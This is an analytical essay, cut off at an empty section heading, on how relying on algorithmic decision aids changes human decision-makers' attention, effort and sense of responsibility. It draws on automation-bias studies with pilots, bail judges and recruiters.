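# How Deferring to Algorithms Changes What Human Decision-Makers Care About, and Why It Matters Ethically

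## How deferring to an algorithm could change what a decision-maker cares about

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and employers use algorithms to help people decide whether to pay a benefit, hold a defendant in jail before trial, order a test, or call an applicant for interview. Much of the research on these tools is about whether they improve decisions. A smaller literature, spread across economics, psychology, management and philosophy, is about how they affect the person who decides. An official who regularly follows recommendations may start to look at different information in a file, read it less carefully, worry about different mistakes, or stop feeling that the outcome is hers. Researchers can test whether these changes happen, but whether they matter when the decisions get better is an ethical question, and probably a harder one.

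Imagine a caseworker in a welfare office assessing a claim for disability benefit. At first she works without software. She reads the form and the doctor's letter, sees that the dates don't match, and phones the claimant, who explains that he changed clinics halfway through his treatment. She weighs the harm of refusing a man who cannot work against the harm of paying one who can, and approves the claim. Some months later the office installs software that puts a recommendation, such as "refuse", and a risk score at the top of each file. The decision is still hers, and she can still read the letter and phone the claimant. But forty files are waiting, and in her experience the recommendation is usually right.

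### Five parts of what moves her

A decision-maker's motivational structure is everything that moves her when she decides. It has five parts: the ends she weighs, the features of the case she attends to, the effort she spends, the reasons she acts on, and the responsibility she feels. In a real office these would probably change together, but they are worth distinguishing because people readily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

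Suppose only a claims officer's goals change. She still reads files as closely and phones as often as before. But after a year of files that show the risk of overpayment at the top, she cares more about avoiding overpayment, and she refuses a claim she would once have approved on the same facts.

Deferring to a score could also change what a decision-maker pays attention to, even if her goals stay the same. She may spend the same twenty minutes on a file but focus on whatever the score seems to measure, and miss the mismatched dates. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness in machine learning, gives an example of this kind of oversight. One system for deciding who should get a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Anyone thinking about the person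 would have seen that the question was meant to help judge how much care they needed.

A decision-maker who defers to an algorithm may also put in less effort, spending four minutes on a file instead of twenty. Experiments on pilots have examined two ways this can go wrong, automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is following an automated cue instead of checking the other evidence, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the aid did not flag. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its failure rate and the stakes call for, so spending less time on files that a reliable tool has already sorted may be sensible.

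Deferring to an algorithm can change a decision-maker's reasons without anyone else noticing. If she refuses a man's benefits claim, he gets the same letter whether she refused because he can work or because the algorithm recommended refusal. The difference would show only if the algorithm had recommended paying him, because she would still have refused in the first case but would have paid in the second.

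A decision-maker can stop feeling responsible for a decision even if everything else she cares about stays the same. She might study an applicant's file, agree on the merits with the recommendation to refuse him, and still feel that the system refused him. Part of what fades is the discomfort of seeing herself, or being seen, as having done wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a similar effect in institutions, where using software can make a decision seem to come from no one.

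### Aid, delegation, deference and override

The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The caseworker's software is a decision aid, an algorithm that gives a score or recommendation to a human who formally decides. If the office let the software refuse claims by itself, that would be delegation, which means handing the decision or the task itself to an algorithm, with or without a later review. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a spectrum from no algorithm at all, through forecasts alone and forecasts with explicit recommendations, to rules that dictate the outcome. To get from a forecast such as "moderate risk" to a recommendation such as "release him", someone has to choose how much risk is too much.

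A person defers to an algorithm when they adopt its output because the algorithm gave it, without forming their own judgment of the case. Two caseworkers who see identical screens can differ in whether they defer. Agreement is poor evidence of deference, since a caseworker who accepts nearly every recommendation may have read each file and reached the same conclusion. An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. The procedure for overriding can be very easy. In the Kentucky bail system that Albright studied, a judge only had to say a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk". The ease of the procedure is separate from what the judge expects to happen if she overrides and turns out to be wrong.

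The effect of deferring also depends on what the algorithm's output represents. Some software applies rules written by officials, some reproduces past human decisions, and some applies rules that its makers derived from data. A caseworker who defers to the written rules is at least deferring to her agency's policy, but if the software imitates past decisions, she takes on her predecessors' habits, including any bad ones.

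### The argument

The following worry is reconstructed from the work of several authors who hold parts of it, though none puts it in quite this form.

1. A good decision-maker responds to the features of the case in front of her.
2. When she defers, she responds to the algorithm's output instead.
3. Repeated deference weakens her attention to those features and her concern for the person.
4. That attention and concern have value, as a means to good decisions or in themselves.
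5. So deference has a cost, which better outcomes may outweigh but do not remove.

Steps 2 and 3 are empirical claims. Step 4 is a moral one.

Step 2 is true of any single act of deference by definition, so the empirical question is how often people who see a recommendation actually defer. One reason to expect deference is what Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, calls offloading. In one of his examples, a hiring manager named Hallie has over 250 applications and too little time, so she lets a filter cut them to fifteen, interviews six people and hires someone good. She is committed to fairness, but the filter may well have rejected people unfairly, and she can't question it as she could an assistant. Karlan objects that her decision no longer matches her values, but the values themselves have not changed. Because this problem can arise for someone who cares as much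 as ever, his objection differs from the one in step 3 and is easier to defend.

Deferring to an algorithm is somewhat like following a rulebook. A caseworker with a rulebook responds to the rulebook, and bureaucracies adopted rulebooks partly to keep personal whim out of decisions. But to apply a rule about how far a claimant can walk, she has to find out how far he can walk. When she gets a recommendation from an algorithm, that work has already been done, or appears to have been.

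The claim that repeated deference weakens attention and concern is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum defend a similar claim in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. They distinguish judgment, which takes imagination and empathy and includes working out which values a situation calls for, from reckoning, which is calculation on data with the values fixed beforehand. They argue that decisions both express a society's morality and help to form it, so people who come to mistake reckoning for judgment may end up with a poorer morality. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure decision-makers before and after they begin deferring to algorithms. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* treats the sensible allocation of attention as a moral skill that algorithms can undermine. Moral deskilling is the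 loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to notice and judge the moral features of a case. The paper is about recommender systems on online platforms, though, and the caseworker's risk score, unlike those systems, was not designed to keep her scrolling.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) comes closest to direct evidence among these works. It analyses over fifty thousand predictions from an experiment with five treatments, in which participants made a prediction before they saw the algorithm's. Those who constantly received the algorithm's advice learned to imitate it in their first predictions. So repeated exposure can change a person's own judgment, and she may absorb the algorithm's biases along with its strengths. The finding doesn't show whether exposure also changes what people care about.

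*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) defends the moral premise by arguing that where life or liberty is at stake, human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even when experts agree that the algorithm got it right. The argument rests on recognition respect, which is owed to anyone simply as a person, unlike esteem for merit. But not all concern has value. Karlan imagines another version of Hallie, who doesn't care about fairness and whose unfair shortlist fits her values perfectly. He finds no value in that fit. Similarly, a caseworker who had mostly been attending to claimants' accents would lose little by deferring, which is why step 1 is about a good decision-maker.

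The conclusion depends heavily on which half of step 4 one accepts. Suppose the office becomes fairer on average after adopting the software, meaning that across all cases it makes fewer errors or has smaller gaps in error between groups. If the caseworker's attention mattered only as a means to correct decisions, it is hard to see what loss remains, unless the office still needs her attention for something, such as noticing when the software has gone wrong. If attention and concern matter in themselves, there is still a loss however good the results, though it might be small.

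### The view that an aid only improves the facts

The standard defence of decision aids is that they improve officials' estimates of the facts without changing their values, which contradicts step 3. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, attribute this assumption to the policymakers who promote risk scores. They split a decision into two stages, predicting the risk and then weighing it against other things, such as a defendant's liberty. According to the standard defence, the score affects only the prediction.

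A small formula makes the disagreement exact. A judge must detain or release a defendant before trial. Let p be the probability that he commits a new offence if released, W the weight she puts on detaining someone harmless, and L the weight she puts on releasing someone who offends. Detaining him is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. The expected cost of releasing him is pL. She should detain, by her own lights, when pL is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

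p > W/(W + L).

The right-hand side is her decision threshold, the probability above which she detains a defendant, and it depends only on how much she minds each kind of error. With W = 3 and L = 2, it is 0.60. A colleague who minds new offences more, with W = 3 and L = 3, has a threshold of 0.50. If a defendant has p = 0.55, detaining him has an expected loss of 1.35 for both of them. Releasing him has an expected loss of 1.10 for the judge, so she releases him, but 1.65 for her colleague, who would detain him. They agree on the forecast and all the other facts, and differ only in how much they mind new offences.

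An aid that only informs the judge changes p. If the argument above is right, an aid can also change W or L, or the attention and effort the judge puts into the estimate.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add one term to the same formula. The term, written here as D, is an extra personal penalty the judge bears when she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. When the recommendation is to detain, her threshold becomes W/(W + L + D). With W = 3, L = 2 and D = 1, that is 0.50, so she now jails the defendant at 0.55, as her colleague would. When the recommendation is to release, her threshold becomes (W + D)/(W + L + D), or about 0.67. She minds a new offence more than before only when the algorithm had recommended detaining the person who commits it.

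D might come from fear of an audit or public backlash. It might also come from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains relative to a reference point, which here is the recommendation. A judge who counts such losses one and a half times adds half of L, exactly 1 here, when she wrongly releases someone against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a judge who incurs a penalty for any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong. If that penalty is greater than W, she will follow a recommendation to detain someone she is certain is harmless.

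Attention and effort affect p, not the threshold. A judge who stops asking questions in court keeps her old W and L but brings less of her own knowledge to the estimate, so a change in p is not necessarily the improvement claimed in the standard defence.

### Telling a change of motive from a change of belief

If the judge detains more people once she sees the risk score, she may have raised her estimates of defendants' risk or lowered the level of risk at which she detains someone. Court records will look the same either way, so a researcher needs to know what she believed about each defendant. But as Green and Chen point out, asking people about risk makes them think about risk, which is the effect under study. In their experiment, some participants therefore estimated risk while others made decisions, with and without the score, and the average estimate for each defendant stood in for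 what the deciders believed. If people who see the score detain more often at the same perceived risk, a change in their risk estimates can't fully explain the increase. The method's weakness is that the deciders may have judged the defendants' risk differently from the people who estimated it.

Albright tries to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk forecast behind it. Kentucky judges could already hear whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk when, in June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for the low and moderate groups. If recommendations work only by giving judges information, those who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions. But the law also made it compulsory to tell judges the risk level during the phone call, so Albright has to estimate how much of any change came from some judges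 learning it for the first time. Even a clear effect of the recommendation would not show why judges changed their decisions. In her model, the only harm judges face is to their reputations, and a judge who feels safer from blame may care about defendants exactly as much as before.

The timing of a change in decisions can also help explain it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. An election date carries no information about a defendant, so a change in the judges' beliefs is a poor explanation. Because the change was so brief, it is also hard to interpret as a lasting change in what the judges valued.

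To test whether the change lasts, researchers would have to take the aid away again. They would compare the caseworker's habits before the software arrived with her habits after the office switched it off, such as how long she spends on a file, whether she phones, and whether she catches dates that disagree. If she made fewer phone calls, she might have lost the habit but still care. To test whether she still cares, the researchers would need to see whether she makes a sacrifice, such as staying late to help a claimant whose file is in a mess.

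## Automation bias and complacency among pilots in a flight simulator

In a flight simulator, experimenters decide when a gauge goes into the red and whether the automated aid announces it, so they can count what people miss. It is harder to measure how much a welfare caseworker overlooks, because nobody has a complete list of what was in the file to notice. In the 1990s, a group of psychologists working with NASA used simulators in this way to study how people behave when an aid is usually right. They counted the two forms of automation bias separately, as omission errors (missing a problem that the aid did not flag) and commission errors (following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence).

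### Students flying with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press, while the others had only the map and the gauges.

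The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students who had the aid knew it could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. An event counted as missed only if the student did not respond at all. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they had a correct gauge or map in front of them. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

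Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses in each group. The third-row figure for unaided students is their total minus the rows above it.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
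| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, it is worth having. But it does more harm than good if a mistake on one of the twelve events it handled badly is more than about 1.8 times as serious as any other mistake. Those twelve events in the simulator were no more serious than the rest, but the claims that software handles badly in a benefits office might be, since they are probably the unusual ones, like that of the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems.

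The students did not make these mistakes because they overrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and on average they guessed that it announced about 81%. Their opinion of it did make some difference, since those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka's own summary has this the other way round, with the students who thought the aid most reliable making the fewest errors. But her negative correlations are with the estimated rate of failure.)

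A follow-up experiment tested several remedies on 144 students. Some flew alone and others with a co-pilot, who shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. Having a co-pilot made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they made just as many omission errors as everyone else.

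### Professional pilots

Students flying for course credit might be careless in ways that pilots are not, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots in a simulator. The pilots were all used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Their flights contained the same kinds of opportunity for error as the students' flights, and they made such errors too. NASA also tested pilots in crews of two and again found automation bias, but that study can't show whether a second pilot helps because it didn't test pilots flying alone.

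When the pilots later described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were absent. A pilot who acts on a false fire warning may recall other signs of fire. This makes deference harder to detect, because a person can sincerely believe that she looked at the evidence and made up her own mind. If a caseworker says she compared the dates on the form and the letter, that may not be enough to show that she did.

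Experience evidently does not remove automation bias, and equipment design may add to it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies interface design as a contributor to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### Steady reliability and divided attention

People monitor an automated aid more closely when its reliability varies than when it stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people without flight training steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engines. They also had to catch any engine faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught far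 fewer of the missed faults than the others did. When monitoring was the only task, though, people caught these faults well, so constant reliability makes people complacent only when they have other tasks to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links both complacency and automation bias to attention. Researchers had mostly treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the automated task to the ones they must do by hand. They then miss the machine's failures, or act on its advice without taking in the evidence against it. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

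If this account is right, a lapse in attention is weak evidence of how much someone cares. A mother cooking dinner while her husband watches the baby will look at the baby less often than if she were alone with it, but we wouldn't conclude that she loves it less.

### Why people stop checking

Limited attention explains why people must leave something unchecked, but not why they leave the machine's work unchecked. They might because checking takes effort, because they treat the machine as an authority, or because they feel the task is now partly the machine's responsibility.

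Skitka tested whether people discount the other evidence after looking at it or never look at it properly. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying a plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

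So when the evidence took no effort to find, the students used it sensibly. Skitka concludes that people who make commission errors in the simulator have mostly failed to check, which fits the idea that they are saving effort. The students were sensible only on average, and many leaned somewhat towards the computer or the gauges. It is also easier to be sensible about an imaginary engine fire, with the reliability of each instrument written on the page, than about a real one.

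The direct evidence on effort gives this explanation less support. Students with the aid reported trying just as hard as students without it, and found the experiment just as difficult. They also steered no better, as they might have if the aid had freed them to concentrate on the joystick. However, the questions about effort were about trying to improve steering and respond faster, so a student could have tried very hard at both and still saved effort by not looking at the gauges.

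Two similar tests, about a car and a nuclear power station, suggest that some commission errors have little to do with machines. In the power station test, the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating and should be shut down. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown, especially if doing nothing could have released radioactivity. In the flight simulator, the aid usually recommended an action while the gauges implied that none was needed, so some of the students who followed it may simply have preferred acting to waiting.

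*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives the clearest statement of the idea that people treat the machine as an authority. In it, Cummings discusses software that helps military personnel make decisions that can harm people. She argues that if users see an interface as a legitimate authority, their sense of moral agency may weaken, and that the interface can act as a "moral buffer" between them and the harm. The students with the imaginary engine fire showed no general readiness to obey the computer, but they were comparing two instruments rather than receiving an order, and their choices would not have hurt anyone.

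Further evidence suggests that feeling less responsible plays a part. Students in the first simulator experiment rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Psychologists call a similar effect in groups of people social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. An aid might have the same effect as an extra colleague. But the students gave their ratings after the flights, and a student who had ignored the gauges might have said that they were the aid's job because that was a comfortable explanation.

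Saving effort and feeling less responsible are both motivational, because effort and responsibility are part of what moves a person when she decides. Treating the machine as an authority is motivational only if the pilot follows it because she feels it is entitled to decide, which changes the reasons she acts on. If she follows it because she thinks it is more accurate than she is, her belief about the facts has changed, but she may be as anxious as ever to save the plane. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59), so belief probably accounts for part of the effect.

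Alberdi and co-authors (2009) object to the language of "over-reliance". They argue that errors made with computer support have several different causes, and that the term suggests remedies, such as more training, that address only some of them. Their objection is persuasive for omission errors. When an aid that announces 94% of problems is silent, there is probably no problem, so looking less often is reasonable up to a point. The students who used the aid in the simulator probably looked too rarely and were complacent, because those without it caught nearly all of the same events while steering just as well.

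All of this happened in a single session with the aid switched on. Skitka's results support the claim that people pay less attention to the case in front of them when they have a reliable aid, but they don't show that this continues after the aid is removed.

### Making people answer for their decisions

If people check less because they feel less responsible, making them accountable should lead them to check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students in the same kind of simulator. Different groups were accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses, their steering, or nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or steering did not have the same effect.

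This is better evidence about motives than the questionnaire, because the experimenters decided who would be accountable for what. Feeling watched in general can't explain the result, since the students who were accountable for their speed were also being watched. The students seem to have focused on what they expected to answer for. A caseworker in the welfare office whose manager counts closed files is accountable for speed, so if she behaves like these students, she will go on missing what the software misses.

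The evidence on professional pilots is less clear. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern from parallel studies of students and pilots.

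Working pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an experimenter's demand may add little. Or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. The comparison between pilots can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the pilots their sense of responsibility. It does suggest that making someone formally responsible may not make her feel responsible, which matters for laws that rely on human overseers to guard against automation bias, such as the European Union's AI Act.

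### Wrong advice from language models

The aids in these simulators gave short instructions, such as which button to press. A language model can also produce a long, fluent explanation, which may be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All of them diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model, but the researchers had planted errors in some of the advice given to one group. That group's diagnoses were clearly less accurate.

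This trial closely resembles the simulator studies because its errors were planted, and the doctors' training did not fully protect them. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show that these doctors would have done better with no advice. A wrong diagnosis also doesn't necessarily count as deference, because a doctor who thinks over a bad argument and finds it convincing has formed her own judgment, even if it is a poor one.

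AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs, put their users in a position more like a pilot's. Many of them ask the user's permission before they act. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved the great majority of these requests. A high approval rate is no better evidence of deference here than in a welfare office, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. To find out whether users read the requests, someone would have to do what the NASA researchers did and plant some that a careful user ought to refuse.

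People who approve fewer individual actions may not be paying less attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approving each step more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from checking everything to watching for problems. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether they caught the problems that mattered.

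### When people reject good advice

Other research finds people relying on algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's (in some experiments, their own). Those who had watched the algorithm perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's.

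In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), however, Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. Experts can therefore err by ignoring good advice as well as by failing to notice bad advice.

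The circumstances of the experiments explain much of the difference. The people who rejected the algorithm had been shown its mistakes, had little else to occupy them, and decided in advance whether to use it. The students in the flight simulator had no choice about having the aid and were busy with the joystick. They could discover its mistakes only by looking at the gauges, which they had stopped doing. Someone who rarely checks an aid may therefore never see the errors that would discourage her from using it.

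Both patterns can appear in the same person. The students in the simulator thought the aid was less reliable than it was, but they still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce. Similarly, a caseworker might complain that the new software is full of mistakes, then return to a pile of forty files and read closely only the ones it has flagged.

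## Effort and skill among recruiters and endoscopists who use a reliable aid

The students in the flight simulator all had the same aid, so we can't tell from their mistakes whether a better one would have made them more careless. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a later experiment in which participants had aids of different quality. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform for freelancers and gave them a task close to their normal work.

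### Recruiters with better and worse aids

Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to interview. Recruiters were told to judge applicants only on their mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants were good enough. For each application, recruiters saw a name and buttons that revealed parts of the CV when clicked. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

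One randomly chosen group of recruiters had no aid. The other groups had an aid that recommended whether to interview each applicant. Depending on the group, it was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The instructions included the aid's accuracy. Recruiters practised on twelve applications, the last eight with the aid if they had one, and learned after each application whether they had been right. They then assessed 32 more without feedback.

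The table gives averages for those 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For recruiters with an aid, each accuracy and time figure is the unaided average plus the aid's estimated effect.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per applicant | Agreement with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
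| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
| Almost always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% aid spent about eleven seconds longer on each applicant than those with the 85% aid. They didn't click on significantly more parts of the CV, so they presumably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already found.

Recruiters with the 85% aid spent about as long on each applicant as recruiters with no aid, while those with the worse aid spent longer. The paper's title suggests that a good aid makes people less attentive, but it is more accurate to say that the worse aid made them more attentive. Even that effect may not last, because the extra time compared with having no aid fell from about twelve seconds in the first half of the main task to about eight in the second.

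Whether the better aid led to worse decisions depends on the measure. Recruiters with the 75% aid made the right decision slightly more often, but chance could easily explain the gap of one percentage point (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also asked recruiters how confident they were in each decision, and combined confidence and correctness into a score that was highest for people who were confident and right. The 75% group scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference at the edge of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

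Popular accounts make the result sound much firmer than it is. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it "clear and striking". On average, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than unaided recruiters on both measures, but Ethan Mollick, in a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), writes that they made worse decisions.

Collins also makes the more basic objection that, if anything, the recruiters relied on the aid too little. Those who used the 85% aid were right only 74% of the time, but they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

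Judging roughly from the rates of agreement, recruiters with the 85% aid corrected about half of its mistakes but overruled about a fifth of its correct recommendations. Their overrides did more harm than good because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. Recruiters with the 75% aid apparently corrected nearly all of its mistakes but overruled almost a third of its correct recommendations, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. That rate of correction is surprisingly high for people who would have misjudged more than a quarter of applicants by themselves, so these estimates may be fairly inaccurate.

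Experienced recruiters benefited more than inexperienced ones from the aid that was 75% accurate, but less from the aid that was almost always right. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters' tendency to think for themselves.

The reason the recruiters behaved differently is also unclear. The instructions said that the 85% aid had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% aid had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that any effect came from these words, not the percentages. He doubts that a second experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

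The final questionnaire asked recruiters whether they felt personally responsible for their decisions. Their answers might have shown whether a better aid makes people feel less responsible, but the paper doesn't report them.

### When checking is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua explains the recruiters' behaviour with a model in which investigating an applicant takes effort but always gives the right answer. A recruiter therefore investigates only when the aid leaves her unsure enough. A more precise aid does so less often, so she investigates fewer people and sometimes accepts a mistake that she would have caught by investigating.

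A simpler version of the idea applies to the caseworker in the welfare office, who has a recommendation in front of her and must decide whether to check it. Let q be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d the probability that checking will reveal a mistake if there is one, V the value she puts on correcting it, and c the cost to her of checking. She gains V only if there is a mistake and she finds it, so her expected gain from checking is q × d × V. She should check, by her own lights, when

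q × d × V > c.

Suppose d = 0.5, V = 100 and c = 2. She then checks only if the aid is wrong in more than 4% of cases, because 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, she checks every file and finds half the mistakes, which leaves 2.5% of claims wrongly decided. The office then buys a better aid, which is wrong in 3.5% of cases. The expected gain from checking falls to 1.75, which is less than c, so she stops checking and wrong decisions rise to 3.5% of claims. Without checking, the new aid would have to be wrong in fewer than 2.5% of cases to do better than the old aid did with checking.

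The caseworker is better off with the new aid. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 and each check as a loss of 2, her average loss per file falls from 4.5 with the old aid to 3.5 with the new one. Claimants are worse off, unless she uses the time she saves to help them, such as by deciding claims sooner.

She has stopped checking in this example, but that doesn't prove that she cares less. V is still 100, so she minds a wrong refusal as much as she did before. How much she cares also still affects what she does. If V were 200, she would check any aid that was wrong in more than 2% of cases, including the new one, and only 1.75% of claims would be wrongly decided.

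A researcher who wanted to know whether a recruiter's concern about mistakes had changed could look for the error rate at which she stops checking the software. Suppose it was 4% when the software arrived and 8% a year later. She might now care half as much about correcting a mistake, she might have become half as good at finding mistakes, or checking might take twice as much effort because the files had grown longer. The researcher would need separate evidence about the recruiter's skill and workload before concluding anything about her motives.

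The rule treats checking as a choice, unlike the accounts that attribute complacency to competing demands on attention. It also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the recruiters overruled many correct recommendations. It doesn't explain why recruiters with the 75% aid took longer than recruiters with no aid. Perhaps they reconsidered when they disagreed with the aid.

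### When an organisation does better with a less reliable AI

If better aids can make people stop trying, an organisation might sometimes prefer a worse one. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this would happen. In their model, an AI and an employee both look for a good project. The AI finds one with probability E, and the employee finds one with probability e, which rises with her effort. Other things being equal, she prefers to make less effort.

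Suppose first that the AI has the final say. The employee's work then matters only when the AI has found nothing, and the better the AI is, the less often that happens. In one version of the model, her best choice is e = 1 − E. If the organisation is equally happy with a project that either of them picks, what matters is the chance that at least one of them succeeds:

E + (1 − E) × (1 − E).

With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, the employee tries hard enough to succeed 80% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. If the organisation improves the AI until it succeeds 50% of the time, she reduces her effort until she also succeeds 50% of the time, and the chance falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the organisation finds fewer good projects with the much better AI. To do better than it did with the 20% AI, it would need one that succeeded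 more than 80% of the time.

The employee in this example has no bad motives, and the organisation likes the projects she picks. She still gets as much from a good project, but her own search is less likely to make a difference. So in this model, as in the caseworker's example, people put in less effort without caring less.

A less reliable AI is better for the organisation only if the employee's preferred projects are reasonably good for the organisation and her effort falls steeply as the AI improves. Otherwise, the organisation should want the best AI it can get. A perfect AI would also be better than a less reliable one, because it needs no help from her.

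In the model, an employee who makes the final decision tries at least as hard as one who doesn't, because she can act on whatever she finds. This is a reason to leave decisions with the caseworker even if she seldom departs from the AI's recommendation. But the employee in the model still tries less as the AI improves, especially if she is content with what it would choose.

This leads Athey and colleagues to an odd possibility, which they call "antagonistic AI". An organisation might gain from an AI biased towards options its employees dislike, because the employees would work harder to avoid accepting those options. In a welfare office, that could mean giving caseworkers recommendations that were unfair to claimants, in the hope that the caseworkers would be annoyed enough to read the files. The model includes only what the organisation and the employee gain, so it leaves out the claimants'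 losses.

Dell'Acqua suggests designing aids to keep people engaged where their attention can improve the result, rather than simply buying worse software. He says stronger incentives might help too. In the caseworker's rule, an incentive raises V, though a cash bonus may do so without making her care any more about the claimant.

### Endoscopists working without their aid

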